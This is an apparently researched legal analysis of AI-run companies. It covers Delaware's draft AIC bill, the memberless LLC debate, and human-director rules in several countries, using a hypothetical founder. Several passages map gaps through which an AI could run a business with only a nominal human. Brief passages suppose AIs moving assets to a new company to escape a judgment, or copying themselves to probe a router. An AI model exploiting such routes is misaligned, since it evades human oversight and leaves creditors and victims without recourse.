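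Bayern replies to the textual points that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law provides for an LLC that temporarily has no members. Several states and the uniform Act also allow a "shelf" LLC, which someone forms without members and keeps until a buyer wants it. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, so the phrase "him or her" can't mean that every manager is human. Bayern adds that even if a memberless LLC does dissolve, it continues to exist while someone settles its affairs. That can take years, and the AI could do it.

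These replies seriously weaken the argument from definitions, but they are less convincing about what legislators meant to allow. A shelf company is expected to gain its first member and a family company its next, whereas no new member would be expected at Tidemark. Bayern accepts that a shelf LLC differs from a self-running one, but replies that most of Scherer's technical arguments would rule out both.

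Those who agree with Scherer can also object that an operating agreement is a contract, and once Dana has left, it is hard to say who its parties are. In two recent decisions, a New York appellate court held that an operating agreement binds only the members who signed it and does not bind the LLC itself unless the LLC also signed, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2025). If Tidemark were a New York company and only Dana had signed, her departure might leave nobody bound to follow the AI. She could have Tidemark sign as well, but a judge might still ask who could enforce the company's promise to a member who had left. Neither case involved AI or a memberless company, and other states may treat unsigned agreements differently.

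Bayern responds to the charge of absurdity by asking how the issue would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. They have lost nothing, and it's not clear what law would let them sue. If the judge declared the LLC dissolved, someone would have to decide whether the seller got the house back and also kept the money. Bayern thinks a judge would see little reason to undo an honest sale, and that if a robot's company did cause harm, the law should deal with the harm rather than with who the company's members are.

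The example favors this view, though, because nobody in it has been hurt. If the photographer wins a judgment that Tidemark can't pay, she will have good reason to argue that Dana's resignation was a sham. A judge who wouldn't interfere with the robot's house might be much less tolerant of a company that had cheated someone and had no human to question.

Bayern also predicted that courts would follow the direction of legislation, which in 2019 seemed to favour software. Vermont had just allowed LLCs to use blockchain technology for their governance "in whole or in part". *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) found that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through code. Wyoming lets an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that coordinates through shared software, and a law clinic has explored whether an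 AI could be the managing member of one, according to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025). But the trend no longer gives Bayern's argument much support, because four states have now passed laws against AI personhood. A judge could cite these laws as evidence of the opposite policy even where they don't strictly apply.

Bayern's 2019 essay cites no decision on a memberless LLC run by software, and it is unclear whether any court had ruled on one by December 2026. The two New York decisions on unsigned agreements are relevant to only one part of the plan. If a test case comes, the plaintiff seems more likely to be a creditor than a neighbour, and the judge in a creditor's suit would have to decide who should pay as well as what the statute means.

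## The view that AI-run companies should be registered openly with a human attached

Bayern and Scherer disagree about what existing statutes allow. A legislature could settle the matter by creating a type of company for AI to run and deciding which humans must be responsible for it. Delaware officials have proposed such a type, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company, its public certificate would disclose this, and its single owner would have to keep enough money in it to cover its debts.

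### The case for giving AI a legal form

John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* essay on companies run by AI, is chief executive of Norm Ai, a firm that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. He and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, announced the AIC in *Fortune* in July 2026. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would fail because software can already do business by itself and the people who build it will test the limits of the law. If the United States gives this activity no legal way to operate, they expect it to move offshore and onto "anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". A recognised company would instead give its victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", and it would have to keep a log of what the AI did.

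Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee behind the proposal, told a meeting in June 2026 that AI agents are already making transactions and that no clear party answers for them when something goes wrong. According to Spotlight Delaware, his example was the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving agents access to stock-trading platforms. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a smaller example in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff at Andon Market, a shop that opened in April as an experiment.

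Callahan's example does not support his argument well. If a Morgan Stanley agent ruins a customer's trade, the customer knows whom to sue. Victims have much more trouble when the person behind an agent is anonymous or has no money, and the people behind those agents have the least reason to apply to a state committee for permission.

The claim about moving offshore is more plausible, and resembles LoPucki's prediction that governments will compete to charter such companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez don't name a business that has moved, but Argentina's government has its own plan for non-human companies, so founders may soon have somewhere else to go. But a founder who dislikes Delaware's conditions doesn't need to go abroad. Dana can already form an ordinary Delaware LLC for $110, do whatever her AI recommends and tell nobody. The proposal would not stop her, because it would reveal only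 the companies that volunteer.

The main reason to volunteer would be protection from liability. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting of the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join was the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. An ordinary LLC already shields its owners from most of its debts, so the proposal has to offer something more.

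### What the draft would put on the public record

The proposal began with House Joint Resolution 7 of Delaware's legislature. After it passed, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee under Callahan to design a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from particular rules. This led to a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The draft leaves the sponsor's name blank and has two chapters. One would set up the sandbox for 30 months, and the other would create the AIC.

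An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the company loses its manager, the owner must temporarily run it personally and appoint another agent within 30 days. If the company has had no AI agent for 30 days, creditors and officials can ask a court to dissolve it.

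The draft also counts an AI agent as a "person", but only where that word refers to the manager. The agent would still own nothing. The company would hold the property and owe the debts, as in Bayern's scheme.

Under the draft, anyone could learn from the register that an AI was in charge. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it, and its certificate of formation must state that an AI agent manages it, describe the business and name the owner. This is an improvement on the ordinary LLC certificate, which need not even name the owner. However, the certificate does not identify the AI. A summary of the AI's structure, abilities and training goes into the private operating agreement, and the owner can change the system without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains accurate.

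An AIC can have only one member, which may be a living human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC. During the trial, the member can't be a human, because the successful applicant to the sandbox becomes the member and applicants must be an "entity", a term that excludes individuals.

Dana therefore couldn't join the trial in her own name. She would first have to form an LLC, say Reyes Holdings, which would apply and then become the sole member of Tidemark AIC. A customer who looked up Tidemark would find Reyes Holdings, and then, by looking that up, an ordinary LLC certificate that might not mention Dana.

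As written, the ban on AICs owning AICs is also easy to avoid, since it covers only direct ownership. Tidemark AIC could own an ordinary LLC, and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC. The draft also does not require any human to own or run the LLC at the top. Two LLCs that owned each other, like Tidemark and Ebb in Bayern's variant, would meet the definition of a member if Delaware courts accepted them as valid companies. The committee that admits applicants could reject such a structure, but the definition does not require it to.

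### The member representative

The draft does require one human for every AIC. The member must designate a "member representative", an individual "to take action by or on behalf of the member". The draft defines an individual as "a living human being", so neither a company nor an AI can fill this role.

The representative has very little to do. The company gives that person's name, postal address, email address and phone number to its registered agent and must report any change within five days. If someone sues the company, the registered agent forwards the papers to the representative as well as to the company. If the plaintiff can't reach the registered agent, the Secretary of State accepts the papers and notifies the representative.

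A representative who accepts the job also agrees that Delaware courts may hear civil and administrative cases against them over the company's business. They can't withdraw this consent, and it continues after they leave the job. A representative in Texas or France therefore couldn't avoid a Delaware lawsuit by arguing that the court had no power over them. A plaintiff could bring a human into court, but would still have to show that the representative had done something wrong. The draft does not make representatives liable for what the AI does.

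The definition does not require the representative to own any of the company, control it or understand its software, so Sam, the part-time bookkeeper, would qualify. Sam would be somewhat easier to sue as representative than as the communications contact of an ordinary LLC, but would know no more about why the AI had sold pirated artwork. Sam's name would not appear on the certificate, because the draft bars anything beyond its list of required contents.

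Several other people could appear in an AIC's paperwork during the trial.

| Role | Must it be a human? | Who gets the name? | What the draft makes that person answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | No, and in the trial it can't be | The public | Keeping the company funded; fraud, wilful violations and business outside its stated purpose |
| Member representative | Yes | The registered agent | Appearing in Delaware courts; no stated liability for the AI's acts |
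| Signer of a filing | Not expressly | The public | Perjury, and losses caused by a statement the signer knew was false |
| Contact for the sandbox committee | Yes | The committee, in confidence | No stated liability for the AI's acts |
| Manager | No, it must be an AI agent | Nobody; the certificate discloses only that there is one | Nothing personally; the company bears the liability |

The sandbox application would give officials more information than the public gets. Applicants must disclose criminal convictions, civil judgments and regulatory action involving their "key personnel", and must swear that they are technically able to shut the AI down. Somebody at Reyes Holdings would therefore need real power over the system, at least at the start. The draft lets the applicant choose that person, who need not be the member representative.

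An AIC would also need a federal tax number, and the application must name a human who controls the company. Delaware can't waive that requirement.

### When the member has to pay

Most of the accountability in the draft falls on the member. As with an ordinary LLC, the member does not owe the company's debts merely for being the member. The draft also prevents an injured person from recovering from the member by arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument or agent, provided that the company was "adequately capitalized" when it acted. This extra protection might attract applicants.

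To meet that test, a company must be able to continue in business and pay its debts on time, with enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or in securities it can quickly turn into cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set.

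If the company is undercapitalised, the member loses the extra protection, and the injured person can argue that the company was a mere instrument. The injured person still has to prove this, so undercapitalisation alone does not make the member responsible for everything the AI has done.

A separate provision could cost the member far more. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the company's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Tidemark AIC has $150,000 in cash and no debts. The photographer sues over the pirated artwork and wins $200,000. Tidemark would need more than $300,000 to cover the judgment and the minimum, so Reyes Holdings would have to put in just over $150,000. If the photographer could enforce that payment, she would receive her full $200,000, whereas she could usually collect no more than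 $150,000 from an ordinary LLC with the same bank balance.

On this reading, the AIC would protect its owner less than an ordinary LLC does. But another section provides that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being its member. Reyes Holdings would rely on that section, and the photographer would reply that the duty to fund the company is separate from the company's debts. The photographer's reading of the text seems stronger, since a funding duty that lapsed whenever the company had large debts would be worth little to creditors. A judge who thought the bill was meant to shield owners might disagree.

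A member that "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of law" is liable even if the company has enough money. The draft's definition of a wilful violation includes cases in which the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. It is less clear when a member has "used" a company that an AI runs. If Dana told the AI to copy famous photographs, Reyes Holdings would plainly be liable. If she told it to sell as many posters as possible and it found the photographs by itself, a court could decide either way.

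The member is also liable if it caused or allowed the company to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Suppose Tidemark's certificate describes an online poster shop and the AI starts lending money to its suppliers. The AI must record every action it takes and the member can read all the records, so even if Reyes Holdings never looked, it would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known. This gives owners a reason to supervise the AI, but only to keep it within the stated purpose. Selling pirated posters, for example, would arguably still fall within that purpose. A founder could also reduce the risk of liability by describing the business broadly, although the draft calls for a "reasonably detailed description".

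The draft addresses one of LoPucki's worries, that nobody could prove intent after an AI broke the law. It presumes that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know anything the agent can derive from its training. These presumptions would make it much easier to prove a case against Tidemark, but they would not help a prosecutor show what Dana intended.

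The member also owes the company duties of loyalty and care, as a director would. But only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce the company's rights, so if Reyes Holdings neglected Tidemark, the party entitled to sue would normally be Reyes Holdings itself. The same rule gives the AI less independence than the proposal's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft the member would have to bring the case.

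Even if a claim against the member succeeds, a human might not have to pay, because the member in the trial is always a company or other entity. An applicant must prove when it applies that it has adequate capital of its own, but the draft does not expressly require it to keep that money afterwards. If Reyes Holdings had paid its cash out to Dana by the time the photographer won, the photographer would need another legal argument to collect from Dana.

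### Signatures, and what happens when the member disappears

The first member must sign the certificate of formation, and the member must sign nearly every later filing. An agent may sign on the member's behalf if the filing affirms that the agent has authority. Each filing must give the signer's name and capacity, and the signer affirms under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. Someone who loses money by relying on a false filing can recover damages from the signer, anyone who caused another person to sign, the company or the member, but only from those who knew that the information was false.

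Sam could sign a certificate for Reyes Holdings without risking perjury, since every statement in it would be true. The threat of perjury discourages lies about who the member is, but the form has no question about who oversees the AI. The draft also doesn't expressly require the signing agent to be human. Under the draft, the AI manager already signs records of its own actions, so someone might try to have it sign filings too, and the threat of prosecution would do little to deter it.

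The rules on membership would close the gap that Bayern found in the LLC statutes. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, without the 90-day grace period in the uniform Act. Membership ends when an individual member dies, an entity member dissolves, or either goes bankrupt. A founder could not use the operating agreement to change the dissolution rule, as Bayern's method does. A new member can take over only by adding its name to the public certificate, and any other transfer is void.

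The draft is weaker on what happens once the member has gone. The member's legal representative "may" wind up the company, meaning sell what it owns and pay its debts, but nobody has to. A creditor or official who noticed could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint someone to do it. Until then, the AI could keep taking orders for the company even though it had legally dissolved.

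Supervision during the trial makes this less likely. Participants must report to the Secretary of State's office and open their records to it, and the office can suspend a company or order its dissolution. Participants may test an AI only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, so Tidemark could sell posters to shops but apparently not to consumers. Before dealing with a shop, Tidemark would have to disclose who its member is, that the test is temporary and where to complain. The photographer would not get this notice, because she never did business with Tidemark.

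### The dispute over the draft

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY, a Philadelphia public radio station that covers Delaware, that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm AI-run companies might do. WHYY's report, *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, also quotes David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania, who called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability".

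The drafters' comments support Bruner. Applicants may ask for an exemption from any state rule, but neither Callahan nor Allan Kyle, another member of the state's AI committee, could predict which rules applicants would pick. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz replied "fair enough" but said he didn't think a company would do it. However, the agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer-protection law would apply in full. Case-by-case approval may be a sensible way to run a small trial, but it leaves the legislature with few rules to judge before it votes.

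Patibanda-Sanchez responded to the charge about liability by telling Bloomberg Law, "We're not trying to shield liability," and explaining that the aim was to define who is liable. Zeberkiewicz, however, described the liability shield as the reason to take part and compared it to the protection that any LLC gives its owners. The two statements are compatible if the aim is to make the company liable instead of its owner. Hoffman worries about what happens when that company can't pay.

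Other critics disagree about how strong the shield is. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered it excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the legal scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would provide the intended protection at all. The draft's conflicting provisions on funding could support either criticism. If courts enforced the member's duty to keep adding money, the shield would offer little protection, and if they didn't, the owner of a company with a modest balance could avoid paying a large judgment.

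The objections reached Congress on 26 October 2026, when James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. Comer warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office told the press it was reviewing the letter, according to TechSpot.

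Comer's question about industry involvement is fair. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for companies to take part. Patibanda-Sanchez, who co-wrote the *Fortune* article with Norm Ai's chief executive, would chair the committee that admits applicants and appoint two of its ten voting members. No one could appeal the committee's admission decisions in court. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had. All this makes the lack of outside review harder to defend, though it doesn't show that the firm has received improper favours.

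The draft's secrecy rules add to the problem because, as Quinn points out, they would exempt many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The public could see who an AIC's member was, but not the application, the backgrounds of the people involved or most of what the company later reported to the state. A journalist who wanted to know which human oversaw Tidemark's AI would have to trust that officials had asked.

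Delaware also has a financial motive. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. The trial would add little to this, because each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. Even 10,000 AICs would bring in only $10 million, or half of one percent of what the state now collects from companies. A larger gain would come only if AICs became a permanent and popular type of company. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks it would be "irresponsible to ignore this" given the state's leading position in company formation.

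No one can form an AIC yet. The proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and no legislator had introduced it, according to Quinn. State representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee, expects the legislature to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

### Other ways to attach a human

Delaware's draft makes a company answer for its AI without settling which AI acted, which can be hard to determine. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with a person in 2030 who taps "Yes" when a phone app offers to speed up their internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some consult another company's model, while a cluster of cheap open-source agents probes the router and looks for nearby access points. If one of them broke into a neighbour's network, the neighbour might never find out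 which program had done it or whether it was still running.

The paper's "thin" identification avoids much of this difficulty by linking what an AI does to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. In the opening scene, that would be the phone's owner. The neighbour would then have the name of someone with a real connection to the act, which Delaware doesn't require of a member representative. But the phone's owner only tapped a button and went to the kitchen, and identifying them doesn't settle whether they or the app's developer should pay for the break-in.

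*How to Count AIs* also proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Its owners lose money when the company pays damages, so even an owner with no personal liability has a reason to care what the AI does. An AIC need not have such an owner, because Delaware would accept a holding company as the owner and a hired bookkeeper as the human. Sam would collect the same fee whether Tidemark prospered or failed. Owning shares doesn't give someone the knowledge or time to supervise an AI, however, and a person who owned a small part of a hundred A-corps would probably watch none of them.

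The paper relies partly on a different kind of deterrence. It predicts that entities of this kind "will respond rationally to legal incentives, like liability". An AI that needed its company's money to pursue its goals would avoid acts that could lead to a costly lawsuit, so the human would matter less as a supervisor. LoPucki's algorithmic entities show that this could fail, because an AI that could move its assets to a new company before a court issued its judgment would have much less to lose.

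Another 2026 proposal would place AI operating companies under holding companies that humans control. The people named would be those who control the holding company, and they could normally replace the AI or close the business. Dana's arrangement with Reyes Holdings would look the same from the outside, but Delaware's draft doesn't require her to keep control of Reyes Holdings. A rule requiring humans to keep control would exclude the paired LLCs and the AIC that owns another AIC through an ordinary company. Those humans would have to explain why they let the AI continue, but the rule wouldn't by itself help a creditor, because a parent company usually loses only what it has invested in its subsidiary.

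## Where the law requires a human and where another company will do

Delaware's draft would require every AI-run company to have a human, though mainly as a contact. Existing company law requires a human director for some kinds of business but not others, depending mostly on the legal form and jurisdiction the founder chooses.

### One human on every British board

Until 2008 a British company could have only other companies as directors. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* changed this by requiring "at least one director who is a natural person". Companies that had only corporate directors in November 2006 had until October 2010 to appoint a human. Companies can still hold the other seats on the board.

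The Act sets few conditions on who can serve as the required human director. Directors must be at least 16, and they can't be bankrupt or disqualified unless they have permission or an exception applies. The Act does not require them to understand the business or take part in its decisions, so Sam the bookkeeper would qualify as the one human on Tidemark's board.

Enforcement is also slow when the human director leaves. Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?* considers a company that has one human director and one corporate director when the human resigns or dies. The company is in breach of section 155 at once, but the section doesn't dissolve it or order it to stop trading. A minister may direct it to appoint a human within one to three months. The company and any officers at fault commit an offence only if it doesn't comply with this direction,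 and in England and Wales the fine can then grow by up to £500 a day.

If Sam resigned, an AI could therefore keep running Tidemark for at least a month without anyone committing this offence. It could probably do so for longer, because officials would first have to notice that he had gone. Once the offence was committed, the only director left to fine might be another company.

Tidemark might also try to give one of the other seats to the AI itself. Lawyers generally assume that a non-human director must be a legal person, which an AI is not. The UK Government's *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform White Paper* acknowledges that the Act doesn't state this explicitly, and says the government will clarify it. The clarification would make little practical difference to Dana, because she can appoint a company to the seat and have that company do whatever the AI recommends.

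### The ban that Parliament passed in 2015

The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* would remove that option in most cases. It would repeal section 155 and insert a new section 156A, under which every director must be human unless an exception applies. Appointing a company in breach of this rule would be void, and the appointing company, the appointed company and any officers at fault would all commit an offence. Ministers could write exceptions, but would have to keep at least one human on every board.

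The ban is still not in force. The government first planned to phase out existing corporate directors by October 2017, but in September 2016 it postponed the ban indefinitely while it considered exceptions, according to *Corporate Directors in the United Kingdom* (Bainbridge, 2017). About two years later, the law firm Browne Jacobson reported several delays in its briefing *Prohibition on corporate directors* but still expected the ban in the "not too distant future".

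In March 2024, the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought into force section 156B, the power to make exceptions to the ban on corporate directors, but not section 156A, the ban itself. The government's legislation website still prints section 156A in the text of the Act, with a note that it was inserted "for specified purposes", so a founder who looked up the law there could easily conclude that corporate directors were already illegal.

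The transition plan in Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, updated on 5 August 2026, schedules other reforms as far ahead as April 2028 but lists the restrictions on corporate directors without a date. *Companies House reform* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya updated on 3 September, calls the timing "unclear".

The ban does not seem close. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), published in June, lists the subjects of the regulations the agency expects in the year to March 2027: limited partnerships, the register of overseas landowners and identity checks on people who file documents. Even after the ban begins, existing corporate directors will have 12 months before they lose their seats. If it began on 1 April 2027, a company already on Tidemark's board could stay until 1 April 2028.

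The planned exception relies on directors having verified their identities. This is less of an obstacle than it was, because around 90% of live companies had completed that process by 18 November 2026, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Ministers still have to write the regulations and find time for them in Parliament.

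The ban may have had some effect just by being enacted. Professional service firms told the UK Government that they had come across fewer corporate directors since 2015, and the government presumed that companies were preparing for the change. Neither the firms nor the government quantified the decline.

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, thinks Britain should repeal its ban on corporate directors or grant exceptions generously. He accepts that corporate directors can hide fraud, and cites a Serious Fraud Office estimate that they were involved in a quarter of the cases it investigated, although few British companies used them. This estimate is stronger evidence than the government offered in its 2020 consultation. But it doesn't measure what share of companies with corporate directors are fraudulent, and the Serious Fraud Office will see many complicated companies because it takes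 on complicated frauds.

Bainbridge would rather have companies disclose more and have the law hold their controllers liable. He and Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago have also proposed "board service providers", firms that would sit on a company's board or, preferably, replace it. This could help the photographer whose work Tidemark pirated, because a professional firm might have insurance, while Sam probably has little money. But it would also make AI control easier to arrange, because one firm could use the same AI to direct hundreds of clients, none of which would need a human on its own board.

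### Counting the humans in a chain

Under the planned exception, a company could serve as a director only if all its own directors were humans with verified identities. This would rule out a chain of three companies in which the first is a director of the second and the second is a director of the third.

Suppose Tidemark Ltd has two directors, Sam and a company called Harbour Ltd. Harbour's directors are a human and Quay Ltd, and Quay's only director is a human. Present law allows this. Section 155 requires each of the three companies to have a human director, so the register would show three human directorships.

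An investigator who followed the chain to its end might not find three different people, because section 155 does not stop Sam, the part-time bookkeeper, from taking all three seats. Adding seven more companies would require seven more searches without necessarily involving anyone else.

The check is weaker if Quay is a foreign company, because section 155 applies only to British ones. British law would guarantee a human on the boards of Tidemark and Harbour, but whether Quay had a human director would depend on where it was registered.

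Under the exception, Harbour could stay on Tidemark's board only if Quay left Harbour's. The investigator would look at two boards instead of three, and every director of Harbour would be a human with a verified identity. The exception would also bar Tidemark and Harbour from sitting on each other's boards, which present law allows if each also has a human director.

One human would still be enough, because the published conditions don't require Harbour's directors to be different people from Tidemark's. Sam could be the only human director of both companies. The exception would make the trail shorter and more reliable, but it might not lead to anyone new.

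It also covers only directors. Quay could leave both boards, buy all of Tidemark's shares and replace Sam whenever he disobeyed the AI. Quay's part in the business would then appear in Tidemark's ownership records, but the rules on directors would add no further check.

In 2020 the UK Government proposed to let foreign companies serve as corporate directors on the same terms as British ones. It later decided to exclude foreign companies altogether, after some respondents to its consultation worried about corporate directors outside the reach of British authorities. It estimated that about 12,000 corporate directors, a third of the total, were foreign or of unknown nationality. Roughly 6,500 came from the European Economic Area and 3,000 from elsewhere, which leaves about 2,500 of unknown nationality.

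For AI-controlled companies, this exclusion may matter as much as the all-human board. Companies House can check its own register to see whether Harbour has human directors. If Harbour were registered abroad, Companies House would have to rely on a foreign registry, which might not publish directors' names.

### British partnerships

A founder could avoid these rules by using a limited liability partnership (LLP), whose members own the business and are generally not liable for its debts. An LLP has no board of directors, and its members can be companies. The white paper exempted LLPs from the all-human condition, along with companies that act as general partners (the partners who run the business) in limited partnerships.

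The government had some reason for this, as respondents had told it that a member of an LLP can be more like a shareholder than a director, and that legitimate investment funds rely on layers of partnerships. It proposed instead that each corporate member name its directors or a managing officer, whose identity Companies House would verify.

Suppose Dana forms Tidemark LLP with two companies as its members. If both are British, section 155 requires each to have at least one human director. If both are foreign, British law does not require a human director anywhere in the structure, although the government's plan would eventually make each member name a person whose identity has been verified. That person could be an employee with little say over the business.

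This gap is easy to find. Companies House lists the abuse of LLPs, along with complex or circular ownership, among the common ways criminals misuse its registers.

### American corporations and LLCs

American law seems stricter at first. Bainbridge describes a universal rule that the directors of an American corporation must be natural persons. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code applies this rule to every board member, whereas British law requires only one director to be a natural person. If Tidemark were a Delaware corporation, Harbour could not be a director.

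But section 141(a) lets the certificate of incorporation give the board's powers to someone else, which is how LoPucki formed a corporation run by an LLC.

Close corporations, which have few stockholders and don't sell shares to the public, have another route. Under the Delaware Code's *Management by stockholders*, their certificates can put the stockholders in charge instead of a board. The stockholders then bear all the liabilities of directors, and the law treats them as directors "unless the context clearly requires otherwise".

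The section's effect on a stockholder that is itself a company is unclear. If the law treats Harbour as a director of Tidemark, Harbour seems to break the rule that directors must be human. Harbour's lawyer would reply that this is the kind of context in which the law requires otherwise. Either way, the section makes whoever replaces the board answerable as a director would be.

Delaware's rule on officers, in Justia's *Officers; titles, duties, selection, term; failure to elect; vacancies* (2023), requires a corporation to have enough officers to sign its documents and stock certificates, and one to keep minutes. Unlike the rule on directors, it does not expressly require them to be natural persons. Legislators could have included the same requirement for officers, so there is a reasonable argument that a company could be one.

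The argument is weaker for an AI, since the same section lets one "person" hold several offices and an AI is not a person in law. It also matters less because a human board can let an AI do a president's work without giving it the title. The state bills against AI officers would be hard to apply to that arrangement, for the same reasons that apply to Dana in Ohio.

An LLC avoids most of these questions because it needs no board, and its members and managers can be other companies. The Delaware Code's *Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement* sets a policy of giving "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". A judge who wanted to read a requirement for a human manager into an LLC's agreement would have to overcome that policy.

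If Dana built her three-company chain from Delaware LLCs, Harbour could manage Tidemark and Quay could manage Harbour. Delaware law would not require a human manager at any level. Each LLC would still have to give its registered agent a human communications contact, but Sam could be the contact for all three. In Britain, each company in the chain would need a human director, though Sam could be the director of all three.

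The white paper is therefore misleading when it lists the United States among the countries that "prohibit corporate directors outright". The prohibition applies to corporations, but a founder who doesn't want a human director can form an LLC instead.

### Germany, Australia, Singapore and France

Germany and Australia also require human directors. Under Germany's law on limited liability companies, only a natural person with full legal capacity can be a managing director. German businesses often put such a company in charge of a limited partnership, so the partnership may have no human manager of its own. But the company in charge must have one, and an investigator will find that person there.

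Australia's Corporations Act also allows only individuals to be directors, and a private company must have at least one who ordinarily lives in the country. Each director needs an identification number, which they keep for life and use for every company. If one person were the director of fifty Australian companies, and so unlikely to be making the decisions at all of them, this identification number would make it much easier for officials to notice.

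Singapore's Companies Act requires human directors, at least one of whom must ordinarily live in Singapore. The residence rule gives local courts a director within their jurisdiction, but it doesn't ensure that this director controls the company. A foreign founder has an obvious reason to hire a resident who will sign documents and not interfere.

France's Commercial Code lets a company sit on the board of a *société anonyme*, the form that most large French businesses use, but that company must appoint a human as its permanent representative. The representative has the same duties and the same civil and criminal liability as a director in their own right, and the company that appointed them is liable too.

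The French rule differs from Delaware's draft, under which the member representative must be human but isn't liable for what the AI does. If Harbour sat on a French board, its representative could still vote as Harbour's AI recommended, but would take a personal risk by doing so without understanding the decision.

| Form | Who may run it | Humans the law guarantees in charge |
|---|---|---|
| British company, present law | Humans and companies | One director |
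| British company, planned exception | Humans, and British companies with all-human boards | One director, and only humans on the board of any corporate director |
| British LLP | Members, which may all be companies | None |
| Delaware corporation | Human directors, unless the certificate gives their powers to others | At least one director in the ordinary case |
| Delaware LLC | Members or managers, which may all be companies | None |
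| German limited liability company | Human managing directors | One managing director |
| Australian private company | Human directors | One director living in Australia |
| Singapore company | Human directors | One director living in Singapore |
| French *société anonyme* | Humans, and companies with a human representative | A human for every board seat |

### How far a founder can choose

The clearest gaps are the Delaware LLC and the British LLP with foreign members. A Delaware corporation that has rewritten its certificate may also be a gap, depending on how a court would read section 141.

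A founder can choose among these forms fairly freely. Dana can form a Delaware LLC without living or trading in Delaware. She could also combine forms. A British company with Sam as its director could deal with customers, while a Delaware LLC run by the AI owned the British company's shares, website and stock of posters. The British register would correctly list Sam as the director, but the AI would make the important decisions through the LLC.

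Ordinary business reasons limit the choice more than the law does. Investors may want a corporation with a conventional board, a large customer may refuse to deal with an unfamiliar foreign partnership, and a second company means more fees and filings. Many founders will therefore end up with a human director whether or not they planned to, but an extra filing fee is least likely to deter the founders most determined to avoid having one.

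All of these rules also depend on someone having registered a legal entity. If Dana sold posters in her own name, she would have no board to fill, but she would own the business and owe its debts herself. An AI that held cryptocurrency in a digital wallet, like the software behind Bayern's vending machines, would not have to name a director either, and there might be no owner to pursue.

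## What the IRS responsible-party rule asks, and what happened when an AI agent applied

A founder who chooses a Delaware LLC to avoid having a human director will usually still need an EIN, and therefore a human to name as the responsible party. Choosing another state or type of company doesn't change this. The IRS also asks who controls the company's money, which most rules about directors don't cover.

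### Who counts as a responsible party

Businesses apply for an EIN on Form SS-4. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) define the responsible party as whoever "ultimately owns or controls the entity" or has "ultimate effective control" over it. This person should have enough control over the company's funds or assets, or enough entitlement to them, to direct the company and decide where its money goes "as a practical matter", whether directly or indirectly.

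A person with a right to an entity's money is not its responsible party unless they also have authority to manage that money. The IRS gives the example of a child who is entitled to an entity's property but has no say in running it. The instructions also say that if a corporation is the general partner of a publicly traded partnership, the partnership must name the corporation's principal officer, who is a human, rather than the corporation itself.

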